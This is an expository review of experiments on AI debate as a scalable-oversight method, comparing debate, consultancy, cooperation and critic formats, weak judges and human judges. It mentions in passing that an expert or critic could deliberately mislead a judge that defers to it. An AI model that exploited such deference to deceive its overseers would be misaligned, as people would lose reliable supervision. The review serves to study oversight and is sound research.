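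The questions came from GPQA and two other very hard tests, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The two pairs of experts were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Jiang and colleagues kept only the 620 cases where exactly one of the two experts was right. The judges were GPT-4o mini and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. The table gives average accuracy, with the last row added for comparison.

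| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge reads a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two independent sets of arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge reads the experts' attempt to agree | 62.1% |
| No judge: always take the better expert's answer | 64.6% |

The arguments in the debates added nothing on average, although debate seems to have more than doubled the judges' accuracy. The experts narrow each question's several options down to two, one of which is right, so a judge that chose between them by tossing a coin would score 50%. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges scored between 33% and 44% after a debate, which means they either preferred the wrong expert or chose an answer that neither expert had defended.

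Letting the experts interact also seems to have hurt the judges' performance. In eight of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and test, judges who read two independent sets of arguments did better than those who read a debate.

On average, cooperation did better than both, but the judge contributed little. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on, so its accuracy was almost entirely the experts' accuracy. The benefit also depended on which experts cooperated. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the judges averaged 67.6%, a little above the 64.9% that Kimi K2 Thinking scored by itself. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, they averaged 56.5%, well below Claude Sonnet 4's 64.4%.

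A simplified version of Jiang and colleagues' analysis shows when cooperation should win. Suppose the experts end up agreeing on the right answer in a share *t* of cases and on the wrong answer in a share *f*, and the judge accepts whatever they agree on. When they still disagree, the judge picks the right side with probability *q*. Cooperation then gives an accuracy of

t + q(1 − t − f)

In a debate the experts never agree, so accuracy is just q. Cooperation is better when

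t / (t + f) > q

The left-hand side is the share of agreements that are correct. For a judge that can only guess between two experts, q is 0.5, so cooperation does better if the experts agree on the correct answer more often than on a wrong one. A judge good at weighing arguments has a higher q and may do better with a debate.

Jiang and colleagues' results for different judges fit this prediction. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, they added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three judges by their unaided accuracy on each test. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, while debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. The ranking is shaky, though. On GPQA, GPT-4o mini counted as weaker than Gemma 3 4B because it scored 24.6% and Gemma scored 26.2%, a difference of two questions out of 126. The result also comes from a single pair of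 experts.

Cooperation requires experts that try to find the truth, and Jiang and colleagues assume that theirs generally do. They also warn that experts may agree on a wrong answer. A judge that accepts nearly every answer the experts agree on offers no protection against this, or against one expert deliberately misleading the other.

### The results side by side

The table compares accuracy with and without debate when the judge could see the whole problem. In Elasky and Nakasako and in *VeRA*, the task was to check proposed answers, so the judge saw those answers even without debate. Where a row gives a direction instead of a percentage, the direction is relative to accuracy without debate.

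| Study | Task | Judge | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Five text tasks | GPT-3.5 | Baseline | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Kenton and colleagues | Five text tasks | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Baseline | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Kenton and colleagues | Five text tasks | Gemma 7B; Gemini 1.5 Pro | Baseline | Lower for both |
| Kenton and colleagues | Questions with images | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Baseline | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |
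| Later GSM8K experiments | School mathematics | Four models | Baseline | Not consistently higher |
| *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* | MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o debaters | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5; GPT-4o mini | 69.2%; 73.0% | 73.15%; 79.25% |
| Elasky and Nakasako | Programming | GPT-5-nano; Qwen3-4B | Baseline | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Elasky and Nakasako | ARC-AGI puzzles | GPT-5-nano; Qwen3-4B | Baseline | No higher |
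| *VeRA* | 195 proposed answers | GPT-5.2 | 73.1% | 87.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Hard questions on which the experts disagree | GPT-4o mini; Gemma 3 4B | 19.6% | 49.2% |

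## When does a critic's objection improve a weaker judge's verdict?

The judge in Elasky and Nakasako's February experiments accepted far more wrong programs when two experts had each written a program and then debated. In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported better results from a format in which one expert proposes a single solution and another reviews it. They dropped competing solutions because debaters have little reason to engage with each other when the judge scores each solution separately. They also replaced the programming test after an audit found possible faults in 646 of its 1,140 problems.

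In the new experiments, the proposer writes a solution. The critic, a second copy of the same model, reads the solution, reasons about it, and then states whether it agrees and why. The critic may agree, unlike the opponent in Kenton and colleagues' open debate, so it never has to invent a flaw in a solution it judges correct. The proposer and critic then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model from the same family labels the solution correct or incorrect.

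Elasky and colleagues compared full debate with three other formats. In one, the judge saw only the solution. In open consultancy, it also read the proposer's defence. In the third, it saw the solution and the critic's opening statement but no rebuttals. Nearly all comparisons used the same solutions in every format, so the differences come from what else the judge read.

### Three judges that improved and two that did not

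The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and the judge's macro-F1 when labelling the expert's solutions.

| Task | Expert / judge | Expert alone | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14 points |
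| ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 0.615 | 0.773 | 16 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1 point |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0 points |

The three large gains are statistically significant, but the two on ARC-AGI-2 are imprecise because each was measured on only about 120 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini runs from 6 to 23 points. The two null results also do not rule out a real gain of 3 to 5 points.

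The Qwen3.5-35B judge's gain came partly from its instructions to be suspicious, which made it do worse when it had no critic. Without those instructions, it did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain fell from 14 points to 7.

A programming problem from the study shows how a critic can help. The task is to build a rooted tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*, or to report that no such tree exists. The root's subtree contains all *n* nodes, and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the sum is at least 2*n* − 1. The proposer's program rejected only sums below *n*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no errors and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct lower bound, the judge rederived it, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the smallest possible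 sum was 5, and rejected the program.

The judge only had to check a short argument and trace a small case, not find the bound or write a working program.

### Rejecting wrong answers

Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from cases like this one. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of all solutions that were wrong but accepted, followed by the percentage that were right but rejected.

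| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |

Debate lowered the first number by 7 to 10 points compared with consultancy for all three judges, and barely changed the second. This is useful for training, because rewarding wrong solutions teaches a model to produce more of them.

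By contrast, Opus 4.5 as judge accepted slightly more wrong grids after a debate than when it saw only the solution (18.5% against 16.0%). It improved because it almost stopped rejecting correct grids. Opus 4.5 solves only 29% of these puzzles, and on its own it often worked out a wrong rule and rejected a correct grid that didn't fit it. A second expert's agreement seems to have corrected this.

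### A critic that is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it.

Whether a critic's objection helps depends on how the critic's verdicts compare with those of a judge that has seen only the solution. Every expert in the study was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including those whose judges gained nothing, so that advantage alone isn't enough. The next table compares the critic's verdicts with the judge's. The critic's macro-F1 is calculated from Elasky and colleagues' counts of its right and wrong verdicts.

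| Judge | Judge, solution only | Critic | Critic's lead | Judge with critic's opening | Judge's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.856 | +0.195 | 0.846 | +0.185 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.898 | +0.179 | 0.896 | +0.177 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.741 | +0.120 | 0.761 | +0.140 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.735 | +0.006 | 0.752 | +0.023 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.731 | −0.058 | 0.773 | −0.016 |

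In all five rows, the judge's gain is close to the critic's lead over the judge. The gpt-oss-20B judge was already better than its critic, despite being the smaller model, so it had little to gain from the critic's objections.

A further experiment supports this. It replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B, which did much better on solutions alone. This reduced the critic's lead over the judge, and the gain from the critic's opening fell from 18.5 points to 4.6.

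### Checking an objection or summarising it

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review the judges' written verdicts, including those from the formats with a critic. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
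| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The three judges that benefited from a critic kept checking when a critic was present, while the other two checked much less. For gpt-oss-20B, the checking rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

In one debate, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, but the right answer was 1. The critic identified the failing input but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss-20B judge then wrote in a table of checks that the program handled 0 as a special case and printed 1. The program had no such special case. The judge dismissed the objection and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The May version of *When does debate help a weak judge* says the judge treated the critic's words as testimony to reconcile instead of a claim to test against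 the code.

This example shows that a judge can fail to benefit from a good objection, but the results don't show that checking is a separate requirement. The two judges that checked less were also the two whose critics had no real lead over them. Such critics would be little help even to a careful judge, so the critic's lead alone can explain all five results. Separating the two explanations would require pairing a judge that rarely checks with a much better critic.

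The checking rates are also approximate. Each comes from 51 to 89 programming verdicts, or from a review of the ARC-AGI-2 verdicts, and no human checked how reliably Claude Opus sorted them. A judge can also appear to check and still be wrong, as when Qwen3.5-35B retraced the samples and then accepted the tree-building program.

### Is the judge deferring to the critic?

The three judges that benefited did not do much better than their critics, as they should have if they had tested the objections and caught some of the critics' mistakes. With the critic's opening, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly below their critics, and Opus 4.5 scored about 2 points above its critic. On the programming problems, macro-F1 was almost the same, at 0.846 or 0.847, whether the judge was Qwen3.5-35B or Qwen3.5-122B and whichever prompt it had. If the judge's own checking mattered much, a better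 judge should have gained more from the same critique.

The June update of *When does debate help a weak judge* tests this more directly by separating cases where the critic was right from cases where it was wrong.

| Judge | Recall when the critic is right | Recall when the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

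When its critic was wrong, Qwen3.5-35B did slightly worse than a coin toss, which would have a recall of 0.5, even though this was the judge that almost always showed signs of checking. Elasky and colleagues think that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's better verdicts, and that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping" them, although the prompt told it to verify the solution for itself.

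If the judge always adopted the critic's verdict, its recall would be 1 when the critic is right and 0 when it is wrong. The actual figures fall between this pattern and full independence. Part of the drop in recall when the critic is wrong may not be due to deference, because critics tend to be wrong on hard problems, where the judge would do badly anyway. The judge and critic also come from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. There is no control measuring the judge's recall on the same problems without a critic.

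Other research shows that judges can give way to criticism that contains no argument. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), model judges assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers then added a remark from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished. The remark reversed an average of 11% of correct verdicts, ranging from 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 14% for Qwen3-235B. A similar test could measure deference in debate by giving the judge the critic's verdict without its reasons. If this improved the judge's accuracy as much as the full objection did, the reasons would not be contributing to the improvement.

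If the judge mostly passes on the critic's verdict, people who trust the critic could use that verdict directly, and the judge gives little protection to those who don't. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to say what they believed, and they mostly erred by missing flaws. They objected to a correct solution in fewer than 2% of cases on ARC-AGI-2 and in 3–11% on programming problems, perhaps because it is easier to write a plausible but wrong trace of a program than to invent a rule that fits several example grids. A critic trying to mislead the judge could exploit this.

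### Rebuttals make no difference

The critic's first statement provided all the benefit. For the three judges that improved, the verdict after that statement matched the verdict after a full debate on 94–99% of problems, and the macro-F1 scores were statistically indistinguishable. In Irving and colleagues' theory, by contrast, debaters narrow a dispute over many turns.

Only Qwen3-4B often changed its verdict after reading the rebuttals. Out of 988 solutions, it switched 104 from reject to accept and 28 from accept to reject. It therefore accepted more solutions, but it was no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues' judges had also done about as well after one round as after three.

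Skipping the rebuttals saves money. With the Gemini models, a full debate cost about $0.49 per puzzle and the critic's opening alone cost about $0.13, not counting the original solution. Rebuttals might still help when developers train experts through debate, but these experiments did not test that.

### The dispute over macro-F1

The reader objected that macro-F1 favours evenly split verdicts. This matters here because judges accept more solutions after reading a one-sided defence. Debate could raise macro-F1 just by making judges accept fewer solutions, even if their verdicts were random.

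Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating how much this effect could be worth. On the programming problems, 73.7% of Qwen3.5-122B's solutions were right. The Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after a debate. A judge that accepted 79.0% at random would have these F1 scores:

- for "correct", 2 × 0.737 × 0.790 ÷ (0.737 + 0.790) = 0.763
- for "incorrect", 2 × 0.263 × 0.210 ÷ (0.263 + 0.210) = 0.234

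The average is 0.498. After consultancy, the judge accepted 86.4%, and a random judge with that acceptance rate would score 0.487. The change in acceptance rate therefore explains about 1 of the 14 points.

They also recomputed the results with Youden's J, and reported accuracy and balanced accuracy. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) ÷ 2, so the two measures always rank judges in the same order. Unlike macro-F1, neither depends on the share of solutions that are right. In one of the paper's examples, 8.3% of the items break a rule. One judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the other items, while another catches 57% and clears 92%. The second judge scores higher on macro-F1, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy.

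The table gives debate's lead over consultancy in points on each measure, including the three mathematics pairings that Elasky and colleagues added in June.

| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-20B | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
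| Programming | Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

Debate's lead is significant on both accuracy and balanced accuracy for five of the eight pairings: the three original successes, plus Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-20B on mathematics. So the choice of measure didn't create the gains, but it does affect their size. For Qwen3.5-35B on mathematics, debate leads by 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 points in accuracy.

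### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

On mathematics, every judge did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after seeing the solution alone, so consultancy is a poor baseline. The macro-F1 scores with a critic look less impressive when compared with the solution-only scores than with the consultancy scores.

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
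| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The gpt-oss-20B judge scored 6 points higher with a critic than under consultancy, but no higher than when it saw only the solution, so the critic only undid the harm from the proposer's defence. Only Qwen3.5-35B did better with a critic than with the solution alone, by 5 to 7 points. Across all three subjects, adding a critic clearly improved on the solution alone in four of eight pairings.

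Mathematics may also be a bad test of critics. In May, Elasky and colleagues argued against using problems graded only on the final answer, because their pilot models often reached right answers through nonsensical steps, even on recent olympiad problems the models were unlikely to have memorised. A critic that correctly attacks such a step can persuade the judge to reject a solution that the test counts as right. Elasky and colleagues suggested grading individual steps instead, but the June results are still based on final answers.

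### Checking a puzzle the judge cannot solve

The Gemini result, which looks the most dramatic, compares scores on two different tasks. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles alone, and it reached a macro-F1 of about 0.9 when it judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions with a critic's help.

A solver must get every cell of the output grid right, while a judge only has to choose between two labels. The judge can reject a grid after finding one contradiction with the puzzle's worked examples, without knowing the right grid.

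Opus 4.5 judged a puzzle where the proposer's grid had 165 wrong cells. After reading only the proposer's defence, it accepted the claim that the output was made of copies and mirror images of the input. It checked the cells the proposer had pointed to, and they matched. In the debate, the critic questioned whether the input could appear twice in the output. Opus 4.5 went back to the five examples, saw that the input appeared only once in each output, and rejected the grid, even though it still hadn't solved the puzzle.

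Other studies also find that models can check work they could not have produced. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three leading models check their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and each was better at judging steps than at writing correct ones. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on other answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025), however, found that on hard problems GPT-4o was little better at checking than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and that checking by either model helped little.

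Gemini 3 Flash can also do better than 12.5%. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a score of 33.6% for it on ARC-AGI-2. The card reports 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 62.5% in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. Differences in settings or in the choice of puzzles could explain the gaps. Both models are now well behind the best, GPT-6.2, which ARC Prize's *Results* listed at 95.8% in November 2026.

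The judge's 0.9 should be compared with the 0.719 it scored when it saw only the proposed grids, so the critic's help added about 18 points. Most of that gain may be deference, since the critic and the judge made almost the same number of errors. Out of 120 solutions, the critic accepted 10 wrong ones and rejected 1 right one. After the full debate, the judge accepted 10 wrong ones and rejected no right ones.

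## Can debate correct a judge's wrong belief, and do humans and models differ?

Judges often have an opinion before a debate starts. Someone who thinks no supersonic airliner has ever flown will read an argument about aviation policy differently from someone who remembers Concorde. Debate should change the first person's mind without talking the second out of a correct answer.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested this with people and language models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies, such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. One statement in each pair is true, and the other is false but fits a mistaken belief about the technology as a whole. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded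 such flights were not viable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Neither had a source to quote, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

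The experiments produced 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

### People who read a debate

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. They corrected 19 of their 54 errors and changed only 4 of their 38 right answers to wrong ones. Answering by coin toss would have made about half of those 38 answers wrong.

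Assigned consultancy had no such effect. The 80 people in that group could question the consultant, but their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. They corrected 16 of their 39 wrong answers and changed 18 of their 41 right answers to wrong ones, about what we would expect if they followed a consultant who was wrong half the time. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than after a debate (58 to 68). With so few people, the nine-point gap between the two groups' final accuracy could be due to chance, so the changes in people's answers are better evidence for debate.

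Carro and colleagues had also asked each person about the technology in general. People whose general belief was mistaken improved from 20% to 44%, and those whose belief was correct improved from 62% to 70%. Debate seems to have helped the first group more, although that group still chose the false statement more than half the time.

It is less clear whether people revised their general belief or only their answer to one question. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same technology. They got 58.4% right, which was not significantly above chance, though Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the correction carried over to the new question.

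### Models that already knew the answer

The table shows results for models with no implanted belief. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates at which judges changed their answers, which are available for people and the five proprietary models.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
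| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 18% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | | |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | | |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044) and the fall for Gemma-3-4B (p < 0.01) are statistically significant; the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 has p = 0.068. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, consultancy lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, which was no better than debate.

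Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their judgments but does not reliably help weaker models. For the proprietary models, most of this difference comes from the judges' accuracy before the debate. A judge that starts out right 85% of the time has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. If people had started at 85% and kept the same rates of correction and loss, they would have finished at about 81%. Three of the five proprietary models corrected a larger share of their errors than people did, and all five lost a slightly smaller share of their right answers.

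These shares are rough because they rest on only 14 to 30 errors per model, and each model judged most debates twice, once in each order. The questions a strong model gets wrong are probably also harder, on average, than those a person gets wrong. Some may have faulty answer keys, since no domain experts checked the statements. Still, the figures give little reason to think that people follow a debate better than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash does.

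The comparison also provides little evidence about questions that the judge cannot answer alone. All eight models, including Qwen2.5-7B, scored higher before the debate than people did after seeing copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate.

The three small open models had more errors to correct than the proprietary models, but their scores still fell, mostly because of the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Carro and colleagues found no such effect in Claude Sonnet 4. A model that favors the first argument this heavily is a poor judge, and averaging over both orders cannot correct its verdicts.

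The instructions may also have limited the models' performance. In the prompt for the final verdict, Carro and colleagues told model judges to use only their earlier belief and the arguments, and not to rely on general knowledge. That knowledge was probably why the models had scored so well before the debate. Human judges were not allowed to look anything up, but they could use what they remembered.

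### Telling a model to believe something false

To get models that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Half the judges received a true belief and half a false one, and all had to "respond authentically from this perspective". The table gives accuracy before and after a debate.

| Judge | Given a true belief | Given a false belief |
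|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

Debate corrected some wrong answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but pushed GPT-5.2 further into error. Overall accuracy rose significantly only for GPT-4o (54% to 61%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (50% to 60%).

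These figures are weak evidence about how models revise beliefs. GPT-5.2 answered 85% of the questions correctly when it was not assigned a belief, so it presumably still had the facts when it scored 17%. It may have been acting out the assigned belief. The debate made it clearer which statement fitted that belief, so a model following its instructions would choose that statement more consistently. This would explain why its score rose with a true belief and fell with a false one. Carro and colleagues accept that conflicting instructions may explain some of their mixed results, because the prompt also told judges to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

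They also tried to change the open models' beliefs without an instruction, by limiting the models' internal activity to resemble that of a chosen character, such as a sceptic with a fear of flying. Used alone, this hardly worked on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which still chose the true statement about 65% of the time when the character was meant to be mistaken. Gemma-3-4B gave more false answers, but it also became less accurate when the character was meant to be well informed.

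Under consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false. Deferring to a consultant that is right half the time would also move accuracy towards 50%.

### Panels of judges

Several judges may be better than one if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%, the highest score people reached in any format.

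Some of this gain is arithmetic. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

With p = 0.576, the accuracy of a single person after a debate, this gives 0.61. Voting helps only when judges are right more than half the time. Discussion did not improve people's accuracy. In groups that talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate, accuracy was 63.0% before talking and 62.2% after, while confidence rose.

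The design of the model panels made their votes uninformative. In a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two received the same implanted belief. After a debate, the majority was right 95% of the time if that belief was true and 12% of the time if it was false, an average of 54%. Panels of seven did no better.

When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged in panels and discussed their answers, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panels had to reach a consensus, 54% of the minority adopted the majority's answer, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority also seemed to abandon right answers more often than wrong ones (26% against 18%), but that difference is not statistically significant.

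Mixed panels of seven judges, drawn from five models, improved from 58% to 64% through discussion. In these panels, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. Carro and colleagues credit diversity, but they mixed the models and gave each judge a demographic profile at the same time. The mixed panels also included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models that most readily dropped a false belief. Panels made only of those two models would show whether the mixture itself matters.

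### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. Their judges decided whether 121 claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views, and the other half thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

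Copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and could cite reliable and unreliable web pages that the judges could not open. Across 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In 448 assigned consultancies, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges equally, by about 7 points. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges, but about half of that lead exists because consultancy made those judges worse. Sceptical judges improved a little under consultancy too, and debate's lead among them was 5 points, which was not significant. In the published version of the paper, which adds claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues put debate's overall lead at 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

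The comparison between debate and consultancy has a flaw. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps more careful. They may have been better at using what they read, although they knew little more to begin with, since their accuracy before reading was only about two points higher.

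The result for consultancy also depends on the rule that consultants defend the truth half the time. By the published counts, judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant defended the truth and 37% of those where it did not. If the consultant were right 70% of the time, the same judges would score 0.70 × 84 + 0.30 × 37, or about 70%, the same as after a debate. A more reliable consultant would raise their score further. This estimate probably somewhat overstates how well consultancy would do, since Kenton and colleagues found that judges are misled less by falsehoods an expert is assigned to defend than by the expert's own mistakes.

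People and models hardly differed here. After a debate, GPT-4o judged correctly 69.8% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, and people 70.1%. GPT-4o reached 78.5% when it was given the demographic profile and opinions of one of the human judges and the debaters knew that profile. But in Carro and colleagues' experiments, implanted beliefs lowered models' accuracy to roughly that of humans. One difference is that the profiles mixed true and false opinions, while Carro and colleagues gave each judge a single belief that directly supported one of the two answers.

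### What people already knew

People can also do well with an AI's help without judging anything it says. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that the participants succeeded by cross-examining the model.

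*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for part of the result: people may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people did best when they did not consult the model, and each extra message was associated with lower odds of a right answer. This pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it, because longer conversations may just reflect harder questions. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where people had five minutes with a long story and could seldom know the answer in advance.

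The strategy can work well even if nobody checks an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring about 55. A model scores 65, and its errors are unrelated to what the person knows. If the person uses the model's answers for the other 60 questions, the pair gets 65% of those right and scores 79, well above either score alone. If the model scores 95, the pair scores 97, only 2 points more than the model alone. The apparent success of oversight would therefore shrink as models improved.

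In a first experiment, Recchia and colleagues removed most of this advantage by choosing questions few people could answer, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The 192 participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after chatting with GPT-3.5, which scored 75% by itself. Under the simple deference formula, someone who adopted the model's answer 80% of the time without evaluating it would also score 71%.

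Participants did more than defer, though. The extended version by Recchia and colleagues examines 72 conversations that ended in a right answer even though the model had got the question wrong when asked directly. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a one-round debate. In an exploratory analysis, reading these arguments made them less inclined to follow the model and more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

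The main experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

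Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote: "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. It need not be irrational, because finding no mistake is a good reason to trust an answer more if the search would usually expose one. But these searches could seldom expose a mistake, because the subjects were specialised and experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggested lines of research were likely to help on the questions it got wrong.

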